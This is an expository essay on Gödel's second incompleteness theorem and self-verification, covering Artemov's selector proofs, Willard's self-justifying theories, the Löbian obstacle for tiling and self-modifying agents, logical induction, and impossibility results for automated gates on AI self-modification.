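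However, checking that object does not help distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. Grobner's theorem about extensions of PA does not assume that they are consistent, so it applies to PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, where 0 = 1 has a one-line proof. The second selector collects the single axiom 0 = 1, finds a proof that this axiom is consistent, and certifies that the one-line proof of 0 = 1 does not prove 0 = 1. Both the certificate and the verifier are valid proofs in the theory.

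The truth definitions don't prevent this, because a theory proves that one of its axioms is true by citing the axiom. The same happens in step 3 of Artemov's selector, which proves the lines of *d* by using *d*. So the assurance has to come from the informal argument, and a person accepts that argument only if they already believe the axioms. Artemov likewise writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust T. For someone who trusts PA, his result shows that an argument for PA's consistency need not go beyond PA's own methods. Cheng considers this a partial vindication of Hilbert's programme.

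Artemov also points out that the standard view relies on informal judgement too, because nothing in the symbols shows that Con(PA) expresses consistency better than Rosser's or Feferman's sentence does. That is true, but the sentences differ mathematically. Con(T) is false for every inconsistent theory T, while Rosser's sentence is true for most of them. Feferman's sentence is true for all of them, and so is the verifier's statement that the selector always succeeds.

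*Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to the same mailing list as Chow's, makes a related criticism of the sentence "for every *x*, PA proves that *x* does not code a proof of 0 = 1". It calls the corresponding notion of consistency very weak and compares it to Rosser's. Artemov replied that he had introduced this sentence only as a technical notion and had himself compared it unfavourably with his real proposal. In a follow-up under the same title, Riki objected that Artemov's informal proof establishes only the same weak claim, and that a weak system of arithmetic can formalise the proof.

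The dispute is about the step from "PA proves C(*x*)" to "C(*x*)". For any particular *n*, PA can take this step because running the selector gives an actual proof of C(*n*). To take it for all *x* at once, PA would have to prove the general statement "for every *x*, if PA proves C(*x*), then C(*x*)". Together with the verifier, this statement implies Con(PA), so PA cannot prove it if PA is consistent.

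### What the car could do with a selector

Suppose the car receives a T-proof *d* and runs the selector on it. The selector outputs a T-proof that *d* does not end in 0 = 1, which the car could have found out by reading the last line of *d*. If that line were 0 = 1, the selector would still output a T-proof that it was not.

The car also can't combine the certificates into a premise for later reasoning. Suppose it has to decide whether to let another program drive. That program acts on T-proofs, and the car tries to show that the program will never prove both that a bridge is open and that the bridge is closed. The car can't inspect the proofs in advance, because the program hasn't found them yet. It needs a statement about all T-proofs, and that statement implies Con(T).

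The theory U, which is T+not-Con(T), shows the gap between a selector proof of consistency and a proof of Con(U). If T is PA, U is consistent and extends PA, so it has a selector proof of its own consistency, but it also proves not-Con(U). An agent that reasons in U can therefore certify that any proof it is given does not end in a contradiction, while also proving that some proof does.

A designer could try adding a rule that lets the car pass from a selector proof to the general claim. Let V be T plus this rule, where the rule covers selectors that output V-proofs. The simple selector that relies on explosion also exists for V, and V verifies it. The rule then gives Con(V), so V is inconsistent by the second theorem. Restricting the rule to selectors that output T-proofs avoids this inconsistency, but the resulting theory contains T+Con(T), a stronger theory whose own consistency the car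 can't prove. Artemov's selector proofs add no new theorems to PA because they include no such rule.

Selectors are more useful for testing a new proposition P. Let T be PA, and suppose the car accepts P if T has a selector proof that T+P is consistent, where the selector's outputs are proofs in T. A contradiction in T+P yields only a proof of not-P in T, so explosion no longer makes the test trivial. 0 = 0 passes, since the selector can turn a proof in T+P into a proof in T and then proceed as before. So this test, unlike the original step 4, can succeed when T is consistent.

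Any P that passes this test also passes the relative consistency test from the last section. If some *x* coded a proof of 0 = 1 in T+P, T could prove by calculation that it did, and the selector would produce a T-proof that it did not, so T would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T) → Con(T+P).

Con(T) therefore fails the relative consistency test. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019. Not-Con(T) passes the test, although it is false. For each finite set F of T's axioms, one program can generate the proof from the last section that F+not-Con(T) is consistent, and T can prove that the program works. Given a proof in T+not-Con(T), the selector finds the axioms of T that the proof uses and supplies the proof that those axioms are consistent with not-Con(T).

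The test accepts some true sentences that PA can't prove, such as slow consistency, the weakened form of Con(PA) that Freund and Pakhomov studied. Gadsby concludes that PA has selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many sound theories that extend it, although he leaves open whether these proofs meet Artemov's informal requirements. He regards Con(PA) as a firm limit for Artemov's programme, and suggests that selector proofs could be useful for relative consistency results.

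### Theories too weak for the theorem

The other way to avoid Gödel's theorem is to keep an ordinary consistency sentence and weaken the theory. Pudlák's version of the theorem limits how strong the theory can be, because it covers every theory with listable axioms that can interpret Robinson arithmetic, in which any two numbers have a sum and a product.

Pakhomov (2019) found a fairly natural theory below this limit in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*. It concerns hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. The theory has infinitely many axioms and proves that each particular set of this kind exists. It also proves a standard arithmetical statement of its own consistency, for ordinary proofs that use modus ponens.

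Every finite set of axioms of Pakhomov's theory has a finite model. Robinson arithmetic has only infinite models, because different numbers have different successors and zero is not a successor. Since Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, an interpretation of it in Pakhomov's theory would need only finitely many of that theory's axioms. The interpretation would turn a finite model of those axioms into a finite model of Robinson arithmetic, which cannot exist. Pakhomov's theory therefore does not interpret Robinson arithmetic, so Pudlák's theorem does not apply to it.

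Pakhomov's theory proves its own consistency, but it can't prove anything that requires infinitely many objects. It proves that 0 exists, that 1 exists, and so on for each particular number, but it doesn't prove that there is no largest number. An agent that reasoned in this theory could not prove that every string has a longer one, or that every proof can be extended by another line. If a designer added enough of these facts as axioms for the theory to interpret Robinson arithmetic, it could no longer prove its own consistency unless it was inconsistent.

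Dan Willard spent many years studying how much arithmetic a theory can keep while still proving its own consistency. His *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) replaces addition and multiplication with operations that never produce a number larger than their inputs, such as subtraction, division and taking the maximum. A statement that *x* and *y* have the sum *z* then becomes a statement about subtracting *x* from *z*. The theory can prove a great deal about sums and products that exist without proving that every pair of numbers has a sum and a product.

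This matters because Gödel's argument repeatedly goes from one proof to a longer one. D3, for example, requires that if S has a proof, there is also a proof that S is provable, and the second proof may have a much larger code. In a theory that doesn't guarantee that large enough numbers exist, this step can fail.

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, summarises the trade-offs, which depend on the method of proof as well as the axioms. A semantic tableau proves a statement by breaking its negation into smaller parts until every branch contains a contradiction. The method has no modus ponens, so a proof can't rely on lemmas and may have to be vastly longer than an ordinary one.

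| Operations that always have a result, according to the axioms | Consistency that some such theories can assert of themselves |
|---|---|
| None of successor, addition and multiplication | Consistency for ordinary proofs |
| Successor and addition | Consistency for tableau proofs, but not for ordinary proofs |
| Successor, addition and multiplication | Neither, for natural theories |

The limit on ordinary proofs applies even when only successor, and not addition or multiplication, always has a result. Willard credits this to an unpublished theorem by Robert Solovay, which assumes that the theory treats addition and multiplication as relations with their usual algebraic properties.

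Some of Willard's theories also prove part of the soundness schema. A number *x* is tangible if some number *v* exists with *x* < *v* − 1. These theories prove that if a sentence S has a proof and *x* is tangible, then S holds when its claims about "every number" are limited to the numbers up to *x*. This limit doesn't change 0 = 1, which makes no claim about every number, so the restricted schema implies the theory's consistency. The theories cannot prove the full schema, even without successor, because a version of Löb's theorem still applies.

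### An axiom of self-consistency

Each of Willard's theories includes an axiom, based on an idea of Stephen Kleene's, that states the theory's own consistency. For any theory S, we can use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence that amounts to "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the axioms of S together with this sentence". Adding this sentence to S as an axiom gives a new theory that proves its own consistency in one line.

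One can add the sentence just as easily to an inconsistent S, and the resulting theory is still inconsistent. Adding it can also make a consistent theory inconsistent, as in the case of Peano arithmetic and the theory Z. Willard therefore calls a theory self-justifying only if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He notes that a theory with the sentence added usually fails the second condition.

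If the car's designer adds such an axiom, its presence shows what the designer wrote but gives the car no information about the other axioms. If those axioms include Robinson arithmetic, an observer who finds the new axiom can conclude that the car's theory is inconsistent.

Willard's examples are consistent, but the evidence for this comes from outside them. He starts from a consistent theory A that contains Peano arithmetic and constructs a self-justifying theory that proves A's theorems of the form "no number passes this check", rewritten in terms of subtraction and division. Anyone who relies on the construction has to believe that A is consistent. Willard compares the self-consistency axiom to an instinctive faith that people seem to need to think at all, and says that it is less than a full proof.

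## What agent designs use instead of a self-consistency proof

Most designs for agents that reason by proof assume that their axioms are consistent. The corrected car from the parable is an example. Its new step 4 looks for a T-proof of the candidate sentence itself, at most one million characters long, and does not check T.

### How the corrected car goes wrong

Let P be the sentence "if the car takes FAST it arrives at 3pm, and if it takes SLOW it arrives at 2pm", and suppose the shuffle puts P first. T contains the road map and an accurate description of the car's program, so the following argument works in T.

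1. Suppose that P has a T-proof of at most one million characters.
2. P comes first, so the car finds this proof and stops searching.
3. P gives SLOW the earlier arrival time, so the car takes SLOW.
4. According to the map, the car then arrives at 2pm, so the clause about SLOW is true.
5. The car does not take FAST, so the clause about FAST is true, whatever time it states.
6. Both clauses are true, so P is true.

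T therefore proves "if P has a proof within the limit, then P". If we ignore the limit, Löb's theorem implies that T also proves P. The car finds the proof, takes SLOW and arrives an hour late. Its map is accurate, its reasoning is valid, and even P is true, because the car never takes FAST.

One reader of the parable objected that step 5 establishes the clause about FAST only on the assumption that the car takes SLOW. That is right, and the assumption rests on the supposition in step 1, which Löb's theorem removes.

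The car's mistake also depends on the shuffle. The map directly implies the correct sentence, which puts FAST at 1pm and SLOW at 2pm, so if that sentence comes first, the car soon finds a proof and takes FAST. If P comes second, behind a sentence that has no proof, step 2 works only if T can prove that the first search fails. T could do this by checking every string up to the limit, but that proof would be far too long for the car to find. A consistent T also has no single proof that covers every possible limit, because by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof would lead to short proofs of the sentence whose search is supposed to fail.

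A car that estimated each route's arrival time from distance and traffic, and then took the quicker route, would avoid these problems. The parable's author suggests that a designer might still want the car to reason about its own program, because the program affects its arrival time. A car that takes right turns slowly, for example, should prefer routes with few of them, and reasoning about its program is a general way for the car to discover such facts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise for agents that are part of the environment they reason about.

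### The objection about the limit

The reader who found the fault in the original step 4 also objected to the use of Löb's theorem. The theorem applies to a theory closed under deduction, which includes every consequence of its axioms however long the proof, but the car finds only proofs of up to a million characters.

T is closed under deduction, but the objection exposes a gap. Löb's theorem requires T to prove "if P has a T-proof of any length, then P". The argument above does not prove this, because the car would never find a proof of two million characters, so step 2 would fail. With the limit included, T proves a weaker conditional, and Löb's theorem does not hold for such conditionals.

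Critch's theorem fills the gap for large limits. Let *p*(*k*) be the sentence P for a car whose limit is *k* characters, again with P first in the shuffle. The six steps don't depend on the number one million, so a single T-proof covers every *k*. Above some threshold *K*, each *p*(*k*) then has a proof of about log *k* characters, which the car finds. Every car with a limit above *K* therefore takes the slow route, so a designer can't fix the fault by raising the limit. It is still unknown whether one million is above *K*.

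### Adopting new axioms

Unlike the corrected car, which never changes its axioms, the AI described in *Löbstacle* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) does. Its first version, D1, acts only when its axioms entail that the outcome will be good. D1 could prove more by adding axioms and becoming D2. Before it does so, it must prove that D2 is consistent, because an inconsistent D2 could justify any action.

This is the original step 4, with T as D1's theory and T+P as D2's. If D1 is consistent, it never finds the proof and never makes the change. Sevilla Molina concludes that D1 will only build successors that are strictly weaker than itself. But a successor need not be strictly weaker, because it can drop some axioms and add others. As the section on possible consistency proofs showed, for any finite part of its axioms, PA proves that the part is consistent together with not-Con(PA). D1 could therefore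 approve a successor that lacks most of D1's induction axioms and has a false axiom added.

### The Löbian obstacle

Many successors would keep the same axioms and differ only in their programs, for example by having a faster search or better sensors. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. They call these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

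Suppose a parent agent acts only when it has a T-proof that the action is good, and it considers building a child with the same rule and theory. From the child's program, the parent can prove that the child will take an action only if T proves that the action is good. To approve the child, the parent must infer "the action is good" from "T proves that the action is good". That inference requires an instance of the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if it proves that the action is good.

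A parent that could work out in advance everything its child might do could supply those proofs itself, but it would have little use for the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a parent be able to approve a child without predicting the child's particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

This failure is called the "Löbian obstacle". Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through it for an agent with two parts. A fallback policy specifies a safe default action for each observation. A suggester, which may be clever but isn't fully trusted, can propose a different action with a T-proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by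 their probabilities.) The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

If the suggester proposes installing a new version of the agent, with a new suggester and a new fallback policy, the agent has to prove four things to justify the installation.

1. The new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one.
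2. In every situation, the new version either takes its default action or takes an action with a T-proof that it is at least as good.
3. An action with such a proof really is at least as good as the default.
4. Installing the new version is therefore at least as good as the old default action.

The agent can get step 1 from its knowledge of the environment and step 2 from the new version's code. Step 3 is the soundness schema. If T proved it, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action, in every situation, is at least as good as the new default. For a car whose default is to pull over and stop, T would prove that driving into a lake is no worse than stopping. If T is an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the agent can't prove step 3, so it can't use this argument to justify even a rewrite that changes almost nothing. The selector proofs that Artemov hopes will help AI systems verify themselves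 don't supply step 3 either.

For some goals, the agent needs less than the full schema. Suppose a program could simulate the car and the roads, and "good" means that the car never crashes. If T proved that the car never crashes and the car then crashed, T could also prove the crash by calculation and would be inconsistent. Con(T) is therefore enough to infer "the car never crashes" from "T proves that the car never crashes". But a consistent T does not prove Con(T), so the agent still cannot make this inference.

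Giving the agent the missing axiom leads to a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some point, by anyone or anything. At each moment the agent can press it or do nothing. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal will be reached, so it accepts doing nothing. The next moment is exactly like this one, so the agent does nothing forever. They call this the procrastination paradox.

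An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete this argument because it can't rely on its future self's proofs, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and say that any remedy for the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

### Successors with other theories

The simplest remedy gives each successor a weaker theory. Let V₀ be ZFC, and let each Vₙ₊₁ be Vₙ plus the soundness schema for Vₙ. An agent that reasons in V₇ can prove step 3 for a successor that reasons in V₆ and then install it. That successor can install one that reasons in V₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in V₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

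Starting at a higher stage allows more rewrites, but the sequence still ends. A designer could add stages beyond the finite ones and number them with ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent that starts at the first infinite stage must give its successor a finite stage, which limits the number of rewrites that remain.

The agent also loses some theorems with each rewrite. For example, an agent that reasons in PA plus the soundness schema for PA can prove that every descent through Gentzen's nested lists ends, but a successor that reasons in PA alone can't. The stronger theory can show that PA has a proof for each depth, and the schema then lets it conclude that the result is true for every depth.

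Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, …. Each Wₙ has axioms stating that, if *n* does not code a ZF-proof of a contradiction, then whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZF is consistent, a calculation can confirm for each particular *n* that it does not code such a proof. An agent using Wₙ can therefore justify a successor that uses Wₙ₊₁, which is no weaker.

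The condition is meant to prevent a contradiction. Without it, W₀ could prove that raising every index in a W₀-proof by one gives a W₁-proof. W₀ could then prove that whatever it proves is true, so by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. But W₀ can also prove that this contradiction would arise if the condition held for every *n*. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, which amounts to proving that ZF is inconsistent. An agent with this theory can trust its successors indefinitely, but it also believes that ZF is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician thinks is false.

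Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, restricted to claims of the form "no number passes this check". One such claim is that the AI never destroys the world. Fallenstein and Soares show that suitable comparisons of total expected utility can also take this form, if future rewards count for less the further away they are. An agent could then justify any number of rewrites.

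Another construction by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gives the parent and the child identical axioms. These include a symbol κ for a number whose value they don't fix. Under one axiom, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This axiom holds trivially when κ is 0, and if all the axioms hold for one value of κ, they also hold for the next. The theory is therefore consistent with κ as large as we like. If a child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. But it isn't clear what κ would stand for in an agent's beliefs about the world.

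### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

One reply to the Löbian obstacle is that an agent need not prove its logic sound before using it. The parent already acts on T-proofs without a proof that T is sound. Its designer could add a rule allowing it to build any child that acts only on the same kind of T-proofs. The parent then only has to check the child's program, which is much easier than proving T sound.

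An observer who believes that T is sound can see that this design is safe for some goals. If every agent in the line either takes only actions that T proves harmless or builds another agent under the same restriction, no agent in the line does harm. The agents can't prove this in T, but their behaviour doesn't depend on proving it.

An agent that follows this rule can never replace T, even with a theory its designers would prefer. The rule also doesn't prevent procrastination. If building an approved child is always acceptable, an agent that should press a button can instead build a copy of itself to do it, and each copy can do the same without breaking the rule. The designer would have to add a deadline or some other requirement that the line of agents makes progress.

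The first cost matters for an agent meant to redesign itself completely, because that agent would need to approve changes to its own logic. Some people who follow this research would rather fix the top level of the design and let everything below it become more capable, in which case the agent would not need to approve such changes.

### What a Gödel machine proves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), the machine makes a rewrite only after its searcher has found a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. The alternative is to keep running the present code, which might find something better later.

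This rule does not require a proof of Con(T). The machine uses its initial axioms without verifying them, including those that describe its hardware, environment and goal. If the designer described the hardware wrongly, a valid proof could lead to a harmful rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle still arises. If a Gödel machine rewrites itself into another that uses the same theory, it can't prove that theory consistent, so it can't rely on the new machine's proofs.

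The machine also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better, because it must show that its present code would do worse. If T were inconsistent, the present code might accept a proof in favour of any action, and that action might happen to be the best one. T can't rule this out, so it can't prove an upper limit on how well the present code would do.

This problem does not arise in some cases. Suppose the car must brake within a tenth of a second, and its searcher takes longer than that to check even one proof. T can then prove by direct calculation that the present code will not brake in time, without considering what the searcher might have proved later. This method does not work for rewrites whose benefits depend on years of further reasoning.

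### Belief without proof

An agent could also estimate the probability that Con(T) is true instead of trying to prove it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor presented a way to do this in *Logical Induction*. Their method assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it does more computation.

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a sentence S pays $1 if S is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. A separate program lists the theorems of T, a few more each day. The traders are polynomial-time programs that decide each day what to buy and sell based on the prices so far.

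Since nobody knows whether most of the sentences are true, the method values a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the theorems listed so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and his co-authors give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor. Each day it combines the orders of a growing set of traders, each with a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combined orders could make at most a tiny profit under any assignment of truth values. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that the logical induction criterion can be met.

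"Logical Induction" includes a theorem about bounded consistency. If T is consistent and *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows, then the market's price on day *n* for the sentence Con(T, *f*(*n*)) approaches $1 as *n* increases.

To see why, suppose that the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could then proceed as follows.

1. Wait for a day when the price of that day's sentence is below 99 cents, and buy one share.
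2. Wait until the sentence appears on the list of theorems. It must appear eventually, because a consistent T proves every true statement of this form by checking strings.
3. Take the profit, which is at least one cent, and start again.

This trader never has more than 99 cents at risk, and its profits grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. That cannot happen if the market is a logical inductor. The same argument works for any price below $1.

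Step 2 may take an extremely long time, but the definition of exploitation sets no deadline, so a sentence's price can be close to $1 long before the sentence is proved. If *f*(*n*) is 2^(2^*n*), then by Friedman's lower bound every T-proof of the sentence for day *n* has at least (2^(2^*n*))^ε characters, for some fixed ε > 0. After some point, the market still prices each of these sentences close to $1 on the day it comes up.

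The theorem extends to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than T. The car could use this result in place of the original step 4. If P is consistent with T, the price of Con(T+P, *f*(*n*)) approaches $1. If P is inconsistent with T and *f*(*n*) keeps growing, the sentence is false from some day on, so traders can profit by selling it and the price approaches $0.

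However, no program can calculate from each P how long the car must wait for a reliable price, because such a program could decide which sentences are consistent with T. The trial-and-error systems discussed earlier have the same limitation.

For the unbounded sentence Con(T), by contrast, the market price settles strictly between $0 and $1 if T is sound. If the price sank towards $0 instead, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 altogether. Because T does not refute Con(T), a truth assignment that makes Con(T) true always remains possible. Every share pays $1 under that assignment, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

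If the price rose towards $1, a trader could do the same with shares in not-Con(T). This time the argument depends on Gödel's second theorem. Since T never proves Con(T), an assignment that makes Con(T) false always remains possible.

The market's price for Con(T, *m*) therefore approaches $1 for every particular *m*, but its price for Con(T) settles below $1. Where it settles depends on how the algorithm weights the traders, so an agent shouldn't read it as a measure of how trustworthy T is. The theorems also assume that T is consistent, so a high price for Con(T, *f*(*n*)) is informative about a stronger theory that the agent is considering, but not about the theory the market depends on.

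*Logical Induction* also gives a replacement for the soundness schema. Roughly, if an agent supposes that its price for S will be above 90 cents on some later day, it now assigns S a probability of at least about 90% under that supposition. This is approximate and holds only in the long run, so an argument like Löb's cannot use it to prove S. Self-reference does not produce a contradiction either. For the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", the price approaches 50 cents as the days pass, and differences too small for the traders to exploit determine whether the sentence is true.

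Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself remove every problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and co-authors designed partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, allows the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to successive agents, using probabilities instead of proofs. They define an earlier version of an agent as trusting a later version if, given the chance to modify the later version, it would not prefer to do so. They would like to apply the same definition to people's trust in AI systems, and to AI systems that are content to let people correct them.

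Their agents use updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses its complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification does no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because every decision comes from a single calculation and no version of the agent has to trust another.

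In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately without knowing its other choices, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red. An agent like this would benefit from modifying itself to always press green.

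The main theorem therefore assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, that the agent knows which decision rule it follows, and that it can estimate the value of its best future choice as well as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it does not need to predict its later actions.

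*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about estimates. If the agent's estimate can be too low by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than the same ε. But for the agent to become fully stable, the error has to shrink to zero uniformly across all available modifications as the agent learns.

Demski and colleagues would like to base a more realistic theorem on logical induction, but they face two difficulties. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for the commitments that an updateless agent is supposed to honour later. The market also cannot directly assign a probability to its own state, because a sentence listing all the prices on a given day would be much longer than any sentence with a price on that day. The researchers describe extra conditions on the prices that might solve these problems, but so far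 they only conjecture that these conditions would lead to a good theorem.

### Gates on self-modification

Developers usually control changes to an AI agent with tests. A program proposes a change, and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or a second AI model, accepts or rejects it. Moser and colleagues ask whether any such gate can always be right.

In this model, an agent is a program that scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A program *q* improves on *p* if *q* scores 1 and *p* scores 0. The gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects the replacement of *p* by *q*. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

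No gate can accept every improvement and reject every other proposal. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, lets us write a program *q* that uses its own code as data. *q* runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* by *q*, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate is wrong in both cases, because if it accepts, *q* outputs 0 just as *p* does, and if it rejects, *q* outputs 1, which is an improvement.

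Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide a nontrivial question about what other programs do. In their next, less familiar result, a search program only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, if the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. It may even read the code that generates the list. The search still fails when the first proposal is a program that runs the search, then outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if not, and every other proposal is *p*. If the search picks the first proposal, that program scores 0. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

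A gate that flips coins and always halts can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal either. If it could, a deterministic program could run it with every possible sequence of coin flips, take the majority answer, and always be right. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent a particular attacker from writing *q*, but *q* still exists. The theorem covers only programs, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

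The positive result replaces the score with one that a program can calculate. This bounded score is 1 only if the agent outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a program can act as the gate by running each proposal and picking the first with a higher bounded score. It finds such a proposal whenever one exists within the limits. The program *q* from the impossibility proof has a bounded score of 0, because it would have to run the gate, which itself runs candidates up to the step limit, and this would take more steps than the limit allows.

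A series of such improvements can still make the agent worse. Suppose there are ten tasks and the first agent solves them all, but too slowly for the time limit. Its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and makes it fail on another. The gate accepts every update because the bounded score rises by one each time and doesn't count the slow successes that are lost. After five updates, the bounded score has risen to 5, but the true score has fallen to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest re-evaluating the agent from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

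Neither result is a version of Gödel's second theorem, although the impossibility proof also uses self-reference. The impossibility result concerns what programs do, and it applies even to gates that use no axioms or proofs. It rules out only a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A gate that rejects everything, for example, makes no false approvals. The second theorem rules out a T-proof of Con(T), which gives no reason why a program could not judge improvements correctly. The positive result doesn't escape the second theorem either, because running programs for a limited time can't rule out arbitrarily long proofs of a contradiction.

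The second theorem applies to a gate that accepts a change only if a formal theory T proves that the change is an improvement, as in a Gödel machine. If T is sound, the gate never accepts a change for the worse, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. This is because a program can list all the changes the gate would accept, but no program can list all the true improvements.

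One improvement the gate misses is replacing *p* with *q*, where *p* is a program that searches through all T-proofs and outputs 1 if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, and *q* is a program that outputs 1 immediately. If T is consistent, *p* runs forever and scores 0, so *q* is an improvement. But a T-proof that *q* improves on *p* would show that *p* never finds a contradiction, and so would give a T-proof of Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent.
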